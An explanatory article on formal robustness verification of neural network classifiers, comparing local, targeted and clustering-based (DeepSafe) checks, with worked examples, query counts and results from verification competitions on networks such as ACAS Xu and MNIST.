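# Local, targeted and data-driven robustness verification of neural networks: inputs tested and input space certified

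## What does robustness verification prove, and about which inputs?

Robustness verification proves mathematically that a neural network's answer stays the same, or at least avoids a particular wrong answer, for every input in a stated region, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone ran. Local verification covers a small neighbourhood around one input. Targeted verification covers the same neighbourhood but rules out only one wrong answer. Data-driven verification covers a larger region that an algorithm finds by grouping labelled data. These approaches differ in how many inputs an engineer has to check and how much of the input space the proofs cover.

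### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier is a function that takes a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and returns a score for each label it can assign. The label with the best score is the answer. For a handwritten digit from the MNIST image collection, the vector holds the brightness of 784 pixels, and there are ten scores. Another common example in this literature is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and return a score for each of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

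The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. Much verification work deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Everything else in such a network is linear, so the ReLUs are what make verification difficult.

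An adversarial perturbation is a minimal change to a correctly classified input that makes the network misclassify it. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepSafe* that in image recognition this change can be noise too faint to see. They also note that adversarial inputs for one network are often misclassified by others, so an attacker does not need access to the target network's weights.

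Calling a change "minimal" requires a way to measure its size, and a norm provides one. If an input consists of two numbers and they change by a and b, the L1 norm of the change is |a| + |b|, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance √(a² + b²), and the L-infinity norm is the larger of |a| and |b|. The points within distance 1 of the original form a diamond under L1, a disc under L2 and a square under L-infinity. The change (0.6, 0.6) has length 1.2 under L1, about 0.85 under L2 and 0.6 under L-infinity, so it falls outside the diamond but inside the disc and the square. With three numbers the shapes become an octahedron, a sphere and a box, and the same names are used in 784 dimensions.

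The choice of norm strongly affects how much an image may change. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an L-infinity radius of 1/255 lets every pixel move by up to one grey level at once, while an L1 radius of 1/255 allows a total change of one grey level across the whole image. The norm also affects whether the solver can represent the region directly. L1 diamonds and L-infinity boxes have flat sides, which linear inequalities describe exactly, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) names both norms as ones its solver can take as input. An L2 sphere is curved, so it does not fit that format directly.

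### What goes into a query and what comes out

A verification query gives a solver the network, a region of inputs, and the negation of the property to be proved. For example, to prove that the network labels every image near a certain 7 as a 7, the solver searches for a nearby image that the network labels differently. If the solver establishes that no such image exists, the property holds throughout the region. If one exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample. If the time limit passes first, the question stays open. The field's annual tool contest uses this format, where "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means a proof and "sat" a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

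*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a small example network with one input, two ReLUs and one output, which returns its input unchanged for inputs between 0 and 1. To check whether the output stays below 0.5, the solver searches that range for an input whose output is at least 0.5, and it finds 0.5 itself. If the range is reduced to 0 to 0.4, the same query has no solution, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in that interval.

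The negation of a robustness property is a list of alternatives. The network could classify an image of a 7 as any of the nine other digits, and each possibility can be a separate solver query. One tested input, meaning one point around which someone seeks a proof, can therefore require nine queries.

Katz and colleagues got all three outcomes, proof, counterexample and timeout, when they ran their solver, Reluplex, on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed ceiling when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and timed out on the other four. A related property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in such situations, failed on 35 of the 36 networks they checked. They later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly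 biased towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample shows that the network breaks the property as written, but someone who knows about aircraft has to decide whether the network or the property needs changing.

### Complete verifiers, incomplete verifiers and attacks

A complete verifier settles every query if it has enough time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the PyRAT tool claim that it does this for ReLU networks. An incomplete verifier is faster but may leave a query undecided. It typically passes the whole input region through the network, replacing the exact set of reachable values at each layer with a simpler, somewhat larger set. If the larger set contains no wrong label, the proof is valid. If it contains one, the enlargement may have introduced it, which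 *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a false alarm, and the query stays undecided.

Most of the leading tools combine incomplete and complete verification. They start with bounds that are quick to compute and, when these are inconclusive, split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each piece again, a scheme known as branch and bound. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the incomplete check needs a fixed number of passes through the network, whereas the complete check can need 2^s times as many, where s is the number of ReLUs that could still be either active or inactive.

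The 2026 competition gives some idea of how many more instances a verifier can decide with the extra effort. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs only an attack followed by an incomplete check. It decided 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, decided 3,164. Most of the difference was in proofs, where SuperSimple had 544 and α,β-CROWN had 1,982. Their counterexample counts were fairly close, at 1,007 and 1,182. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because it took part in only 17 benchmarks to the winner's 24, and the designers of several image benchmarks had already removed the instances that plain bound propagation could verify.

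An attack searches for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradients towards a wrong label. If it finds none, that does not prove that none exists. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains instances with counterexamples planted where standard attacks tend to miss them, to catch verifiers that falsely claim to have proved robustness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, treat verifiers and attacks as giving bounds on the same unknown number, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial neighbour. If a verifier proves robustness within a radius of 0.02 and an attack succeeds at 0.05, the true distance is between the two.

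Even a proof depends on the software that produces it. Solvers mostly compute with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues said that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness, meaning that every claimed proof is correct. The 2026 organisers counted 94 results from one highly ranked tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. One remedy is to have the solver output a certificate of its reasoning that a separate program can check. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can do this for each proof, though only with some of its features switched on.

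### Why small regions are easier

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It first ignores the ReLU constraints, then adjusts its candidate solution to fix any that are violated, and splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only when repeated fixes fail. Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses a newer search procedure and recomputes bounds at every step of the case analysis. The updated bounds settle early whether more of the ReLUs are active or inactive, so those ReLUs don't need to be split.

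Verification can be slow because of the case analysis. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and the query is easy, but n unfixed ReLUs have 2^n combinations, or roughly 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Better search methods usually avoid most of these combinations, but there is good reason to doubt that any method always can. ReLUs can imitate the true-or-false variables of a logical formula, so a fast method for every verification query would also quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, a classic hard problem of finding values that make such a formula true. The search for a counterexample is therefore NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in all cases. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies and repairs flaws in the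 original proofs of this result, and shows that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer.

A small region helps because it fixes ReLUs before the search begins. In the miniature network above, one ReLU receives the input v and the other receives −v. If v can be anything from −1 to 1, either unit may be active or inactive. If v lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the first is always active and the second always inactive, and nothing remains to split. The same effect appears at scale. In 2017 Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness, which makes a demand of the whole input domain, only for networks with a few dozen. (The global query also needs two copies of the network, which accounts for part of the difference.)

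Tools have improved greatly since then. The 2026 competition included an image network with 138 million parameters, although with only 18 instances, some of which altered a single pixel. But the worst case is still exponential, and tools still time out. To build one of the 2026 benchmarks, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5 per cent of the tasks timed out overall, and about 14 per cent on the worst of the six networks.

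### The limits of proof at one point

If all the queries around one image succeed, the guarantee covers only that image's neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues list this as the first drawback of local robustness, because one checks the property at individual points of an infinite input space, and it need not carry over to points that nobody checked. Digital inputs are finite, but an MNIST-sized image with 256 grey levels per pixel can still take about 10^1,888 forms. Ordinary tests also leave inputs unchecked, even when there are many tests. ACAS Xu's developers had a method of running 1.5 million simulated encounters, which the *Reluplex* paper calls insufficient for ruling out faults in a network with continuous inputs.

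Their own small experiment shows that the result at one input is a poor guide to the result at another. They took five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network and checked whether the network's scores changed by less than a set limit within a radius of 0.018 around each. Under the strictest of three limits, three inputs passed and two failed. Running times also varied widely. Under the loosest limit, where all five passed, one proof took 400 seconds and another took more than ten hours.

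Their second complaint was that someone has to choose a radius for each point, and a value that is sensible well inside one label's region is far too large near a boundary, where the label should change. A binary search can find the largest radius that the solver can prove, but each step requires more queries. As a partial answer to the first problem, they suggested drawing the points to check from a distribution that resembles real inputs. This makes the sample more relevant but still leaves gaps between the neighbourhoods. They left the choice of points and radii as an open problem, and expected that a good automatic method would use the distribution of the training data.

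Any comparison of methods has to distinguish the number of inputs tested, along with the queries each input requires, from the space certified, which is the extent of all the regions where the proofs succeeded. Testing more inputs generally certifies more space, but a method could also certify more space per input by placing each region better or making it larger. Larger regions leave more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and they are more likely to contain a real counterexample, so a method that tests fewer inputs with larger regions may have longer queries or failed proofs.

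## What do local and targeted checks certify at one input?

A local check must rule out every wrong label near a single input, while a targeted check must rule out only one. The targeted check takes fewer queries and can certify a larger region around the input, so it suits cases where one kind of mistake is much worse than the rest.

### The two definitions

Let f_j(x) be a network's score for label j at input x, and let c be the label with the highest score at x. The network is locally robust at x within distance r if c also has the highest score at every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. Most verifiers use the L-infinity norm, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025).

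This definition does not require c to be correct. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, a local proof around that image guarantees that the network also mistakes every nearby image for a 1. It therefore makes sense to discard misclassified inputs before verification.

Targeted robustness concerns a single wrong label t. The network is robust against t at x, within distance r, if t does not have the highest score at any x′ in the neighbourhood. Guo, Wan and colleagues, in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, where mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable but mistaking a dog for a car is not. An engineer can also rule out a group of labels, such as every kind of vehicle, with one targeted check for each label.

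### How the radii are related

A network assigns c everywhere in the neighbourhood exactly when it assigns no wrong label anywhere in it. For a network with K labels, a local check is therefore equivalent to K − 1 targeted checks that must all pass. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, present this as a proposition that they had not seen stated before. But Gopinath and colleagues had already relied on it in 2017, when they checked each wrong label in turn and concluded that a region was completely safe if no query returned a solution.

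The same reasoning applies to distances. For each wrong label t, let r_t be the distance from x to the nearest input that receives label t. The local radius R is the distance to the nearest input that receives any wrong label, so

R = min r_t, taken over all wrong labels t.

The local radius R is the smallest of the targeted radii, so the nearest wrong label determines it. Suppose a digit classifier first confuses an image of a 7 with a 9 at distance 0.02, and with a 0 only at distance 0.1. Its local radius is then at most 0.02, however well it separates 7 from 0. A targeted check against 0 needs one query at each distance instead of nine, and it can succeed at distances up to 0.1, but the network may still call the image a 9 beyond 0.02.

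### A case where one wrong answer matters most

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu discuss a network for cars that share the driving with a human. It predicts whether the driver's reaction time will be slow, medium or fast. They propose a targeted check to prove that altering an input labelled "fast" within a given distance never changes its label to "slow", which they treat as the worst change.

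A local check would also require that "fast" never becomes "medium". The three classes divide a continuous scale of reaction times, so some drivers will be close to a boundary, and a tiny change in their measurements should move them into the neighbouring class. A local proof cannot extend past that boundary. A change that skips the middle class is a different kind of error. If it would make the car act on a badly wrong estimate, ruling it out over a wide region is worth more than proving that the class never changes over a narrow one.

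The guarantee works in only one direction. A proof around a "fast" input does not rule out the network labelling some slow driver as fast, which could well be the more dangerous mistake if the car then hands over control too late. Covering that mistake requires separate checks around inputs labelled "slow", with "fast" as the target. Gopinath and colleagues want guarantees in both directions for their example, a network that reads traffic lights. It should never mistake green for red or red for green, but they could tolerate it mistaking green for yellow.

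### Two versions of the targeted property

There are two versions of targeted robustness in this literature, and they can give different radii for the same network and input. Guo and colleagues use the definition given above, in which the target is never the top label. Gopinath and colleagues verify a pairwise property instead, in which the target never outscores the correct label. Their solver looks for an input x′ in the region with

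f_t(x′) ≥ f_c(x′).

If it finds none, c scores higher than t everywhere, so t cannot be the top label anywhere. The pairwise property therefore implies the top-label property.

The converse does not hold, because at some x′ the target may outscore the correct label while another wrong label outscores both, so the network does not assign t there. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample to their query therefore need not be an input that the network labels t. Wan and colleagues also adopted the pairwise version in 2020, but the later *Eager Falsification*, by several of the same researchers, switched to the top-label version.

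The choice between the pairwise and top-label versions of the property makes no difference to a full local check, apart from ties, because the network's answer is wrong whenever any label outscores c. The choice does matter for a targeted guarantee. An engineer whose pairwise query fails should run the network on the counterexample. If the answer is t, both versions are false. If it is another wrong label, the network may still never answer t in that region, and the engineer has to check the top-label version with a separate solver query.

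The pairwise query is simpler to write because it adds only one inequality on the outputs. The top-label query adds K − 1 inequalities that must all hold, because the target has to match or beat every other label.

### A worked example with three labels

Take a toy version of the reaction-time network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and these scores:

- fast = 3
- medium = 2 + x1
- slow = x1 + x2

At the origin the scores are 3, 2 and 0, so the network outputs "fast". Distances are in the L-infinity norm, so each neighbourhood is a square around the origin. A tie counts as a violation.

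The score for "medium" equals the score for "fast" when x1 reaches 1. "Slow" stays below "fast" everywhere within that distance, so the local radius is 1. "Slow" matches "fast" when x1 + x2 reaches 3, and the smallest change that achieves this raises both inputs to 1.5, so the pairwise radius against "slow" is 1.5. But at (1.5, 1.5) "medium" scores 3.5, so the network's answer is "medium". For "slow" to be the top label, it must also match "medium", which requires x2 to be at least 2. The nearest point where "slow" matches both is at distance 2.

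| Property around the origin | A nearest violation | Radius | Area of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is always "fast" | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| "Slow" never outscores "fast" | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 |
| "Slow" is never the top label | (1, 2) | 2 | 16 |

For "slow", the pairwise check covers 2.25 times the area of the local check, and the top-label check covers four times the area. An engineer who needs only the guarantee against "slow" but uses the pairwise check certifies a square of area 9, when the top-label check would certify one of area 16. For "medium", both targeted checks give a radius of 1. They always give the same radius for the nearest wrong label, because when that label's score first equals the correct label's, no other label scores higher.

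These ratios grow quickly with the number of inputs. In n dimensions, multiplying the radius by 1.5 multiplies the volume by 1.5^n. With 25 inputs, that is a factor of about 25,000, and doubling the radius gives a factor of about 34 million. These factors apply when both boxes lie inside the range of permitted inputs. If a box extends beyond that range, the part outside contains no permitted inputs, so the real gain is usually smaller.

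A large gain in volume can also add few realistic inputs. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, making the radius 1.5 times as large multiplies the volume by about 10^138, ignoring the limits on brightness. Yet Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in the L-infinity norm, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Boxes of radius 0.1 and 0.15 around a test image therefore contain no other test image.

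Grese and Pasareanu describe another check at a single input, called sensitivity, which changes one input value at a time and holds the others fixed. In the toy network, raising x1 alone changes the answer at a distance of 1, and raising x2 alone changes it at a distance of 3. Lowering either one never changes the answer, so they suggest separate limits for increases and decreases to capture such differences. Sensitivity helps show which measurements matter most, but each proof covers only a line segment through x, which has no volume. These proofs also can't be combined into a local proof. For example, when the check only has to rule out the answer "slow", each value can rise by almost 3 on its own, but only by almost 1.5 when both rise together.

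### Finding the radius and counting the queries

Each query settles one target at one distance. Grese and Pasareanu mention using a verifier to prove robustness within a distance that the engineer has fixed in advance, and to find the smallest distance at which the prediction changes. Finding the smallest distance usually means repeating the query at different distances. Binary search works because a proof at one distance also holds at all smaller distances, while a counterexample rules out robustness at all larger ones.

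In the toy example, an engineer who knows that the local radius lies between 0 and 2.4 would try 1.2 first. The check fails there because some input within that distance is classified as "medium". It then succeeds at 0.6 and 0.9, fails at 1.05 and succeeds at 0.975. These five steps give a proof at 0.975 and a counterexample within 1.05, and the exact radius of 1 lies between them. Five steps of the same search for the pairwise check against "slow" give a proof at 1.425 and a counterexample at 1.5.

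The number of steps is the base-2 logarithm of the starting range divided by the precision wanted. Ten steps narrow a range of 1 to about 0.001. The number of queries per tested input is then

search steps × target labels.

A ten-step search takes 10 queries for one target. For full local robustness, it takes up to 20 queries with three labels, 90 with ten and 990 with a hundred.

These products are upper limits, because a step fails at the first counterexample and the remaining labels need no query at that distance. A counterexample can also lie closer to the input than the distance tried. If the solver tries distance 1.2 and returns the point (1.1, 0), the radius is at most 1.1. Treating a timeout as a failure keeps the certified radius valid, but the exact radius may be much larger.

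Fewer queries do not always mean less computing time. A targeted search runs its queries at larger distances, where more ReLUs can be either active or inactive. Guo and colleagues ran DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, on 100 images, and even there running time increased with distance. On one convolutional network, the total time at the largest distance was about three times the total at the smallest. A single targeted query at a large distance can therefore take longer than several local queries at small distances.

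Queries for different labels are independent, so they can run in parallel given enough machines, as Gopinath and colleagues suggest. This shortens the wait but does not change the number of queries.

### Why the order of the labels matters

When the network is not robust at the distance tried, the step ends with the first counterexample, so trying the most likely wrong label first can save queries. In the five-step search above, an engineer who always tries "medium" before "slow" needs eight queries, one for each of the two failed steps and two for each of the three successful ones. Trying "slow" first takes ten. With a hundred labels, a failed step could take anywhere from one query to 99. When the network is robust at the distance tried, every wrong label needs a proof, so the order makes no difference.

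Gopinath and colleagues checked the wrong labels from highest to lowest score at the centre of the region, partly because solvers like Reluplex usually find a counterexample faster than they can prove that none exists.

However, scores at the centre do not reflect the size of the region. Guo and colleagues give the example of an image of a 7 to which the network assigns a probability of 72 per cent for 7, 15 per cent for 3 and 6 per cent for 9. These scores rank 3 as the likeliest wrong label whatever the distance. When Guo and colleagues took distance into account, no wrong label was possible at a distance of 3 (presumably in grey levels out of 255). At 5, the candidates were 3, 9 and 2, in that order, and at 7 there were seven candidates, with 9 ranked first.

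To get such lists, they compute an interval for each label's score that contains every value the score can take in the neighbourhood. Simple interval arithmetic makes these intervals too wide. Suppose x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, and two hidden units compute 2x + y and x + 2y. Their values range from 4 to 10 and from 5 to 11. If the output is the second unit minus the first, subtracting the intervals gives −5 to 7. But the output could be −5 only if the first unit were at its maximum and the second at its minimum, and no single pair of x and y produces both. Symbolic interval propagation keeps the formulas, so it can simplify the output to y − x, which lies between −1 and 3. Where a ReLU could be either active or inactive, the method replaces it with linear upper and lower bounds, which makes the intervals somewhat too wide again.

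The "affinity" of a wrong label is the upper end of its interval minus the lower end of the correct label's interval. If this is negative, the wrong label cannot outscore the correct one, and the engineer can drop it without a query. The engineer checks the remaining labels in order of affinity, highest first. In the toy network at a distance of 1.2, "medium" can reach 3.2 and has an affinity of 0.2, while "slow" can reach only 2.4 and is dropped. At a distance of 2.5, "slow" can reach 5 and "medium" only 4.5, so "slow" should be checked first, although it has the lowest score at the centre.

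Wan and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 36 times from an early version of this method with three verifiers. Guo and colleagues then tested four verifiers on eight MNIST networks with between 48 and 48,064 ReLUs, using the first 100 test images and a limit of three hours per run. They define acceleration as the time saved divided by the new running time, so a value of 1 means the verifier became twice as fast. The highest accelerations were about 37 for MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and 218 for DeepZ.

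Little of the largest gain, an acceleration of 218, came from the order of the labels. In that run, DeepZ proved all 100 images robust, so there were no counterexamples to find early. Computing the intervals and sorting took about 98 per cent of the remaining running time, which suggests that the intervals had eliminated nearly all the wrong labels before DeepZ ran. The results for the verifier Neurify, whose highest acceleration was 4.55, are better evidence of the order's effect, because Neurify already discarded impossible labels on its own.

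The gains also shrink as the distance grows. For the smallest network, DeepZ's acceleration was about 12 at a distance of 1, where it proved 96 of 99 images robust. The acceleration fell to 0.2 at a distance of 5, and there was none at 9, where DeepZ proved only six images robust. At large distances the intervals overlap so much that they rule out hardly any labels. DeepZ is also incomplete, and when it fails to find a proof, the procedure has to go on to the next label.

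These experiments are several years old and their verifiers are no longer the leading ones, but researchers still study the order in which a solver should take its subproblems. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, which cites eager falsification, applies ordering to the subproblems that a branch-and-bound verifier creates when it splits a single query.

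### What current solvers can handle

In the annual competition, one local check counts as one query. The competition's file format allows a list of alternatives, so a benchmark designer writes "some other label wins" as a single query. A ten-step search for a local radius would then count as ten queries, even with a hundred labels. The tool still has to work through every label, but it can share calculations between them.

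The 2025 benchmarks give an idea of the sizes and times involved. Kaulen and colleagues list these among them:

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Labels or outputs | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 2 | 20 seconds |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 10 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 100 seconds |
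| TinyImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |

Under time limits like these, the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 2,575 queries in the regular track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The limits show little about what the tools could do with more time, because designers chose them to fit the six-hour total that the 2025 rules allowed for each benchmark.

Not every network with a few million parameters can be verified, because training makes a large difference and so does the type of network. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses networks trained with a fast bounding method, which tends to make them easier to verify. Another benchmark includes the same architecture trained by three methods, two of them intended to make verification easier. The vision transformers in the table are tiny because their layers and attention heads were reduced to make verification feasible,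 and the queries allow each pixel to change by only 1/255. However, both benchmarks leave out the queries that are easiest to prove, so a typical image may be easier to verify than those in the competition.

At 100 seconds per query, a ten-step search around one image could take up to 17 minutes. For a test set of 10,000 images, that comes to as much as 116 days on one machine if every query runs to its limit. Checking at a single fixed distance is much faster, but verifying a set of inputs one by one still took 13 hours on average in Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's experiments on fairly simple networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their tool, BaVerLy, cut this to 5 hours by verifying small groups of inputs together when the network processes them in similar ways.

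## How does clustering turn a dataset into regions to verify?

For local and targeted checks, an engineer must choose which inputs to test and how far to look around each one. DeepSafe uses labelled data to make both choices. It groups nearby inputs that share a label, draws a region around the centre of each group, and uses a verifier to check whether the network gives that label throughout the region. Gopinath and colleagues introduced the method in October 2017 and published a revised version a year later at ATVA, a conference on automated verification.

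### Splitting the data until the labels agree

DeepSafe's clustering extends k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters. K-means picks k random points as initial centres and assigns every data point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its cluster and repeats the assignment and the move until no point changes cluster. The final mean of a cluster is called its centroid. K-means ignores labels, so a cluster of handwritten digits can contain both 4s and 9s.

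Gopinath and colleagues use the labels to decide which clusters to split. They start with as many clusters as there are labels, ten for MNIST and five for ACAS Xu. They keep a cluster if all its points have the same label. Otherwise, they run k-means on it again, with k equal to the number of labels it contains, and repeat until no mixed clusters remain. In their toy example of stars and circles, the first two clusters are both mixed, and the procedure ends with three clusters of stars and two of circles.

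The number of clusters depends on how the labels are arranged in the input space. A label that fills a wide area may need only a few clusters, while an area where labels alternate breaks up into many small ones, some with a single point. K-means finds only a local optimum, so different random starts can produce different clusters from the same data.

The procedure uses every input with a known label, including those in the validation and test sets. If no such data exist, Gopinath and colleagues suggest generating random inputs, labelling them with the network itself and asking the user to check the labels. The clustering does not use the network's weights, so an engineer with independently labelled data can keep the same regions after retraining the network or changing its architecture.

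### Shrinking each cluster to its average radius

The simplest region around a cluster is a ball centered on the centroid, with radius R equal to the distance to the farthest point. The outer part of this ball tends to contain few data points, and some of it may belong to another label. DeepSafe therefore replaces R with r, the average distance of the cluster's points from the centroid.

For example, suppose a cluster contains six points in two dimensions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (2, 2), (−2, −2), (3, −4) and (−3, 4). Its centroid is the origin, and the points' straight-line distances from it are 1, 1, 2.83, 2.83, 5 and 5. The largest distance, R, is 5, and the mean distance, r, is about 2.94. Shrinking the disc's radius from R to r reduces its area from 78.5 to 27.2 and leaves the two farthest points outside. With more input dimensions, the same proportional cut in radius removes a larger share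 of the volume. In five dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves 1/32 of its volume.

Shrinking makes the region more likely to contain a single label but does not guarantee it, because a cluster can be long and thin. Suppose the points (0, 10) and (0, −10) have label A and the point (6, 0) has label B. K-means can put the two A points in one cluster and the B point in another. The A cluster's centroid is then the origin. Both A points are 10 away from it, so the average radius is also 10, and the disc around the A cluster contains the B point. An engineer can detect such cases without a solver by measuring the distance from each centroid to the nearest data point with a different label.

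DeepSafe also ranks the clusters by density, which Gopinath and colleagues define as n/r, the number of points divided by the average radius. The six-point cluster has a density of about 2, and the long thin one has a density of 0.2. They check the densest clusters first and ignore those with low density, because they expect a cluster to have a single true label only if its points are close together.

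This definition of density divides by a length rather than the usual volume. If two five-dimensional clusters have the same number of points and one has twice the radius, the larger one has half the n/r but only 1/32 as many points per unit of volume. A large, sparse cluster can therefore rank above a small, compact one if it has enough points. Among clusters with equal numbers of points, smaller ones rank higher. They are easier to verify, but verifying them certifies less space. A cluster with one point has an average radius of 0, so the verifier has no region to check.

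### One query for each wrong label

For each wrong label t, the solver looks for an input x that satisfies both conditions:

‖x − centroid‖ ≤ r and f_t(x) ≥ f_l(x),

where l is the cluster's label and f is the network's score. This is the pairwise version of targeted robustness. (In ACAS Xu the lowest score is the best, so the second inequality runs the other way.) If no solution exists, the region is safe against t. If no solution exists for any wrong label, the region is completely safe. A network with K labels needs K − 1 queries per cluster, so ACAS Xu needs four and MNIST needs nine.

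Searching for a local radius multiplies the number of queries by the number of search steps. DeepSafe avoids this by setting the radius from the data in advance. However, a single counterexample anywhere in the region, even at its edge, prevents a full proof. A smaller ball around the same centroid might be completely safe, but DeepSafe does not check one.

Gopinath and colleagues also compute a lower and an upper bound for each input variable within the cluster and add these to the query. With these bounds, Reluplex can determine whether some ReLUs are active or inactive before it starts to split cases.

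### Clusters in one norm, proofs in another

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with the L2 norm, so each region is a round ball. Reluplex cannot represent that shape, so they kept the radius r but measured it in the L1 norm. The solver then searched a five-dimensional version of a diamond.

They justify this with the inequality ‖x‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₂, which is reversed. The L1 length is always at least as large as the L2 length. For example, the change (3, −4) has an L1 length of 7 and an L2 length of 5. Their conclusion is still right, because every point within L1 distance r is also within L2 distance r. The diamond therefore lies inside the ball, and any counterexample the solver finds belongs to the cluster's region. But a proof covers only the diamond, as they acknowledge.

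The diamond is a small part of the ball in five dimensions:

- Volume of the L1 ball: (2r)⁵ / 5! = 32r⁵ / 120 ≈ 0.267r⁵
- Volume of the L2 ball: 8π²r⁵ / 15 ≈ 5.264r⁵
- Ratio: 0.267 / 5.264 ≈ 0.051

Each proof therefore covers about 5 per cent of the region that the clustering proposed. The diamond and the ball touch only on the coordinate axes. If all five inputs change equally, the diamond extends only 0.45r from the centroid, while the ball extends r.

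The diamond can also leave out most of the cluster's own data, as the six-point example shows:

| Region around the centroid | Radius | Area | Cluster points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 disc out to the farthest point | 5 | 78.5 | 6 |
| L2 disc at the average distance | 2.94 | 27.2 | 4 |
| L1 diamond with the same radius | 2.94 | 17.3 | 2 |

The points (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are inside the smaller disc but outside the diamond, because their L1 distance is 4.

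A larger diamond, with an L1 radius of √5 × r (about 2.24r), would contain the whole five-dimensional ball. But it would have about 2.8 times the ball's volume, so the proof would be harder and the extra space might include points with other labels. Gopinath and colleagues suggest using a verifier that handles the L2 norm directly. Another option is to form regions with flat sides from the start. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues did this by grouping training points with the same label into boxes. Irfan (2020), in *Verification of DNN for sUAS CA*, reports that in a sample of 1 per cent of those boxes, the median share of the volume proved robust was 99.66 per cent.

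### The assumption of a single true label

A solver can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region, but it cannot prove that the answer is correct. DeepSafe adds an assumption about the world, which Gopinath and colleagues call Hypothesis 1:

if ‖x − centroid‖ ≤ r, then the true label of x is l.

If the assumption holds, a proof means the network is correct everywhere in the region, and a counterexample is a real error. This would be a stronger result than local robustness. Gopinath and colleagues rely on the assumption in the abstract of the ATVA version, where they write that all inputs in a safe region "are guaranteed to be classified correctly".

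The assumption can fail in two ways, one for each outcome of the query:

| | Every input in the region truly has label l | Some inputs truly have another label |
|---|---|---|
| The solver proves that the network always answers l | The network is correct throughout | The network and the cluster are wrong about the same inputs |
| The solver finds a counterexample | The network makes a real error | The counterexample may be the correct answer |

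Suppose a cluster is labelled "clear of conflict", but the true boundary between "clear of conflict" and "weak left" crosses a part of its region that contains no data points. A network that changes its advice exactly at the boundary fails the check, because the solver returns an input with the advice "weak left". A less accurate network that wrongly continues to advise "clear of conflict" past the boundary passes.

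In response to the problem of false counterexamples, Gopinath and colleagues argue that clustering can be trusted to give the right label within the small, dense groups it forms around known inputs, although it could not replace the network as a classifier for arbitrary inputs. A network concentrates on some features and disregards others, which helps it with unfamiliar inputs but, in their view, tends to make it inaccurate very close to familiar ones. They concede that irrelevant attributes, which the network may have learned to ignore, can distort the distances between inputs.

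This reply is convincing for a compact cluster with a known input near its centre. It is weaker when the points surround an empty middle, because the centroid is their mean and may not resemble any of them. The average radius and the density ranking both reduce this risk, but n/r depends only on the number of points and their average distance from the centroid, so it does not reveal gaps between them.

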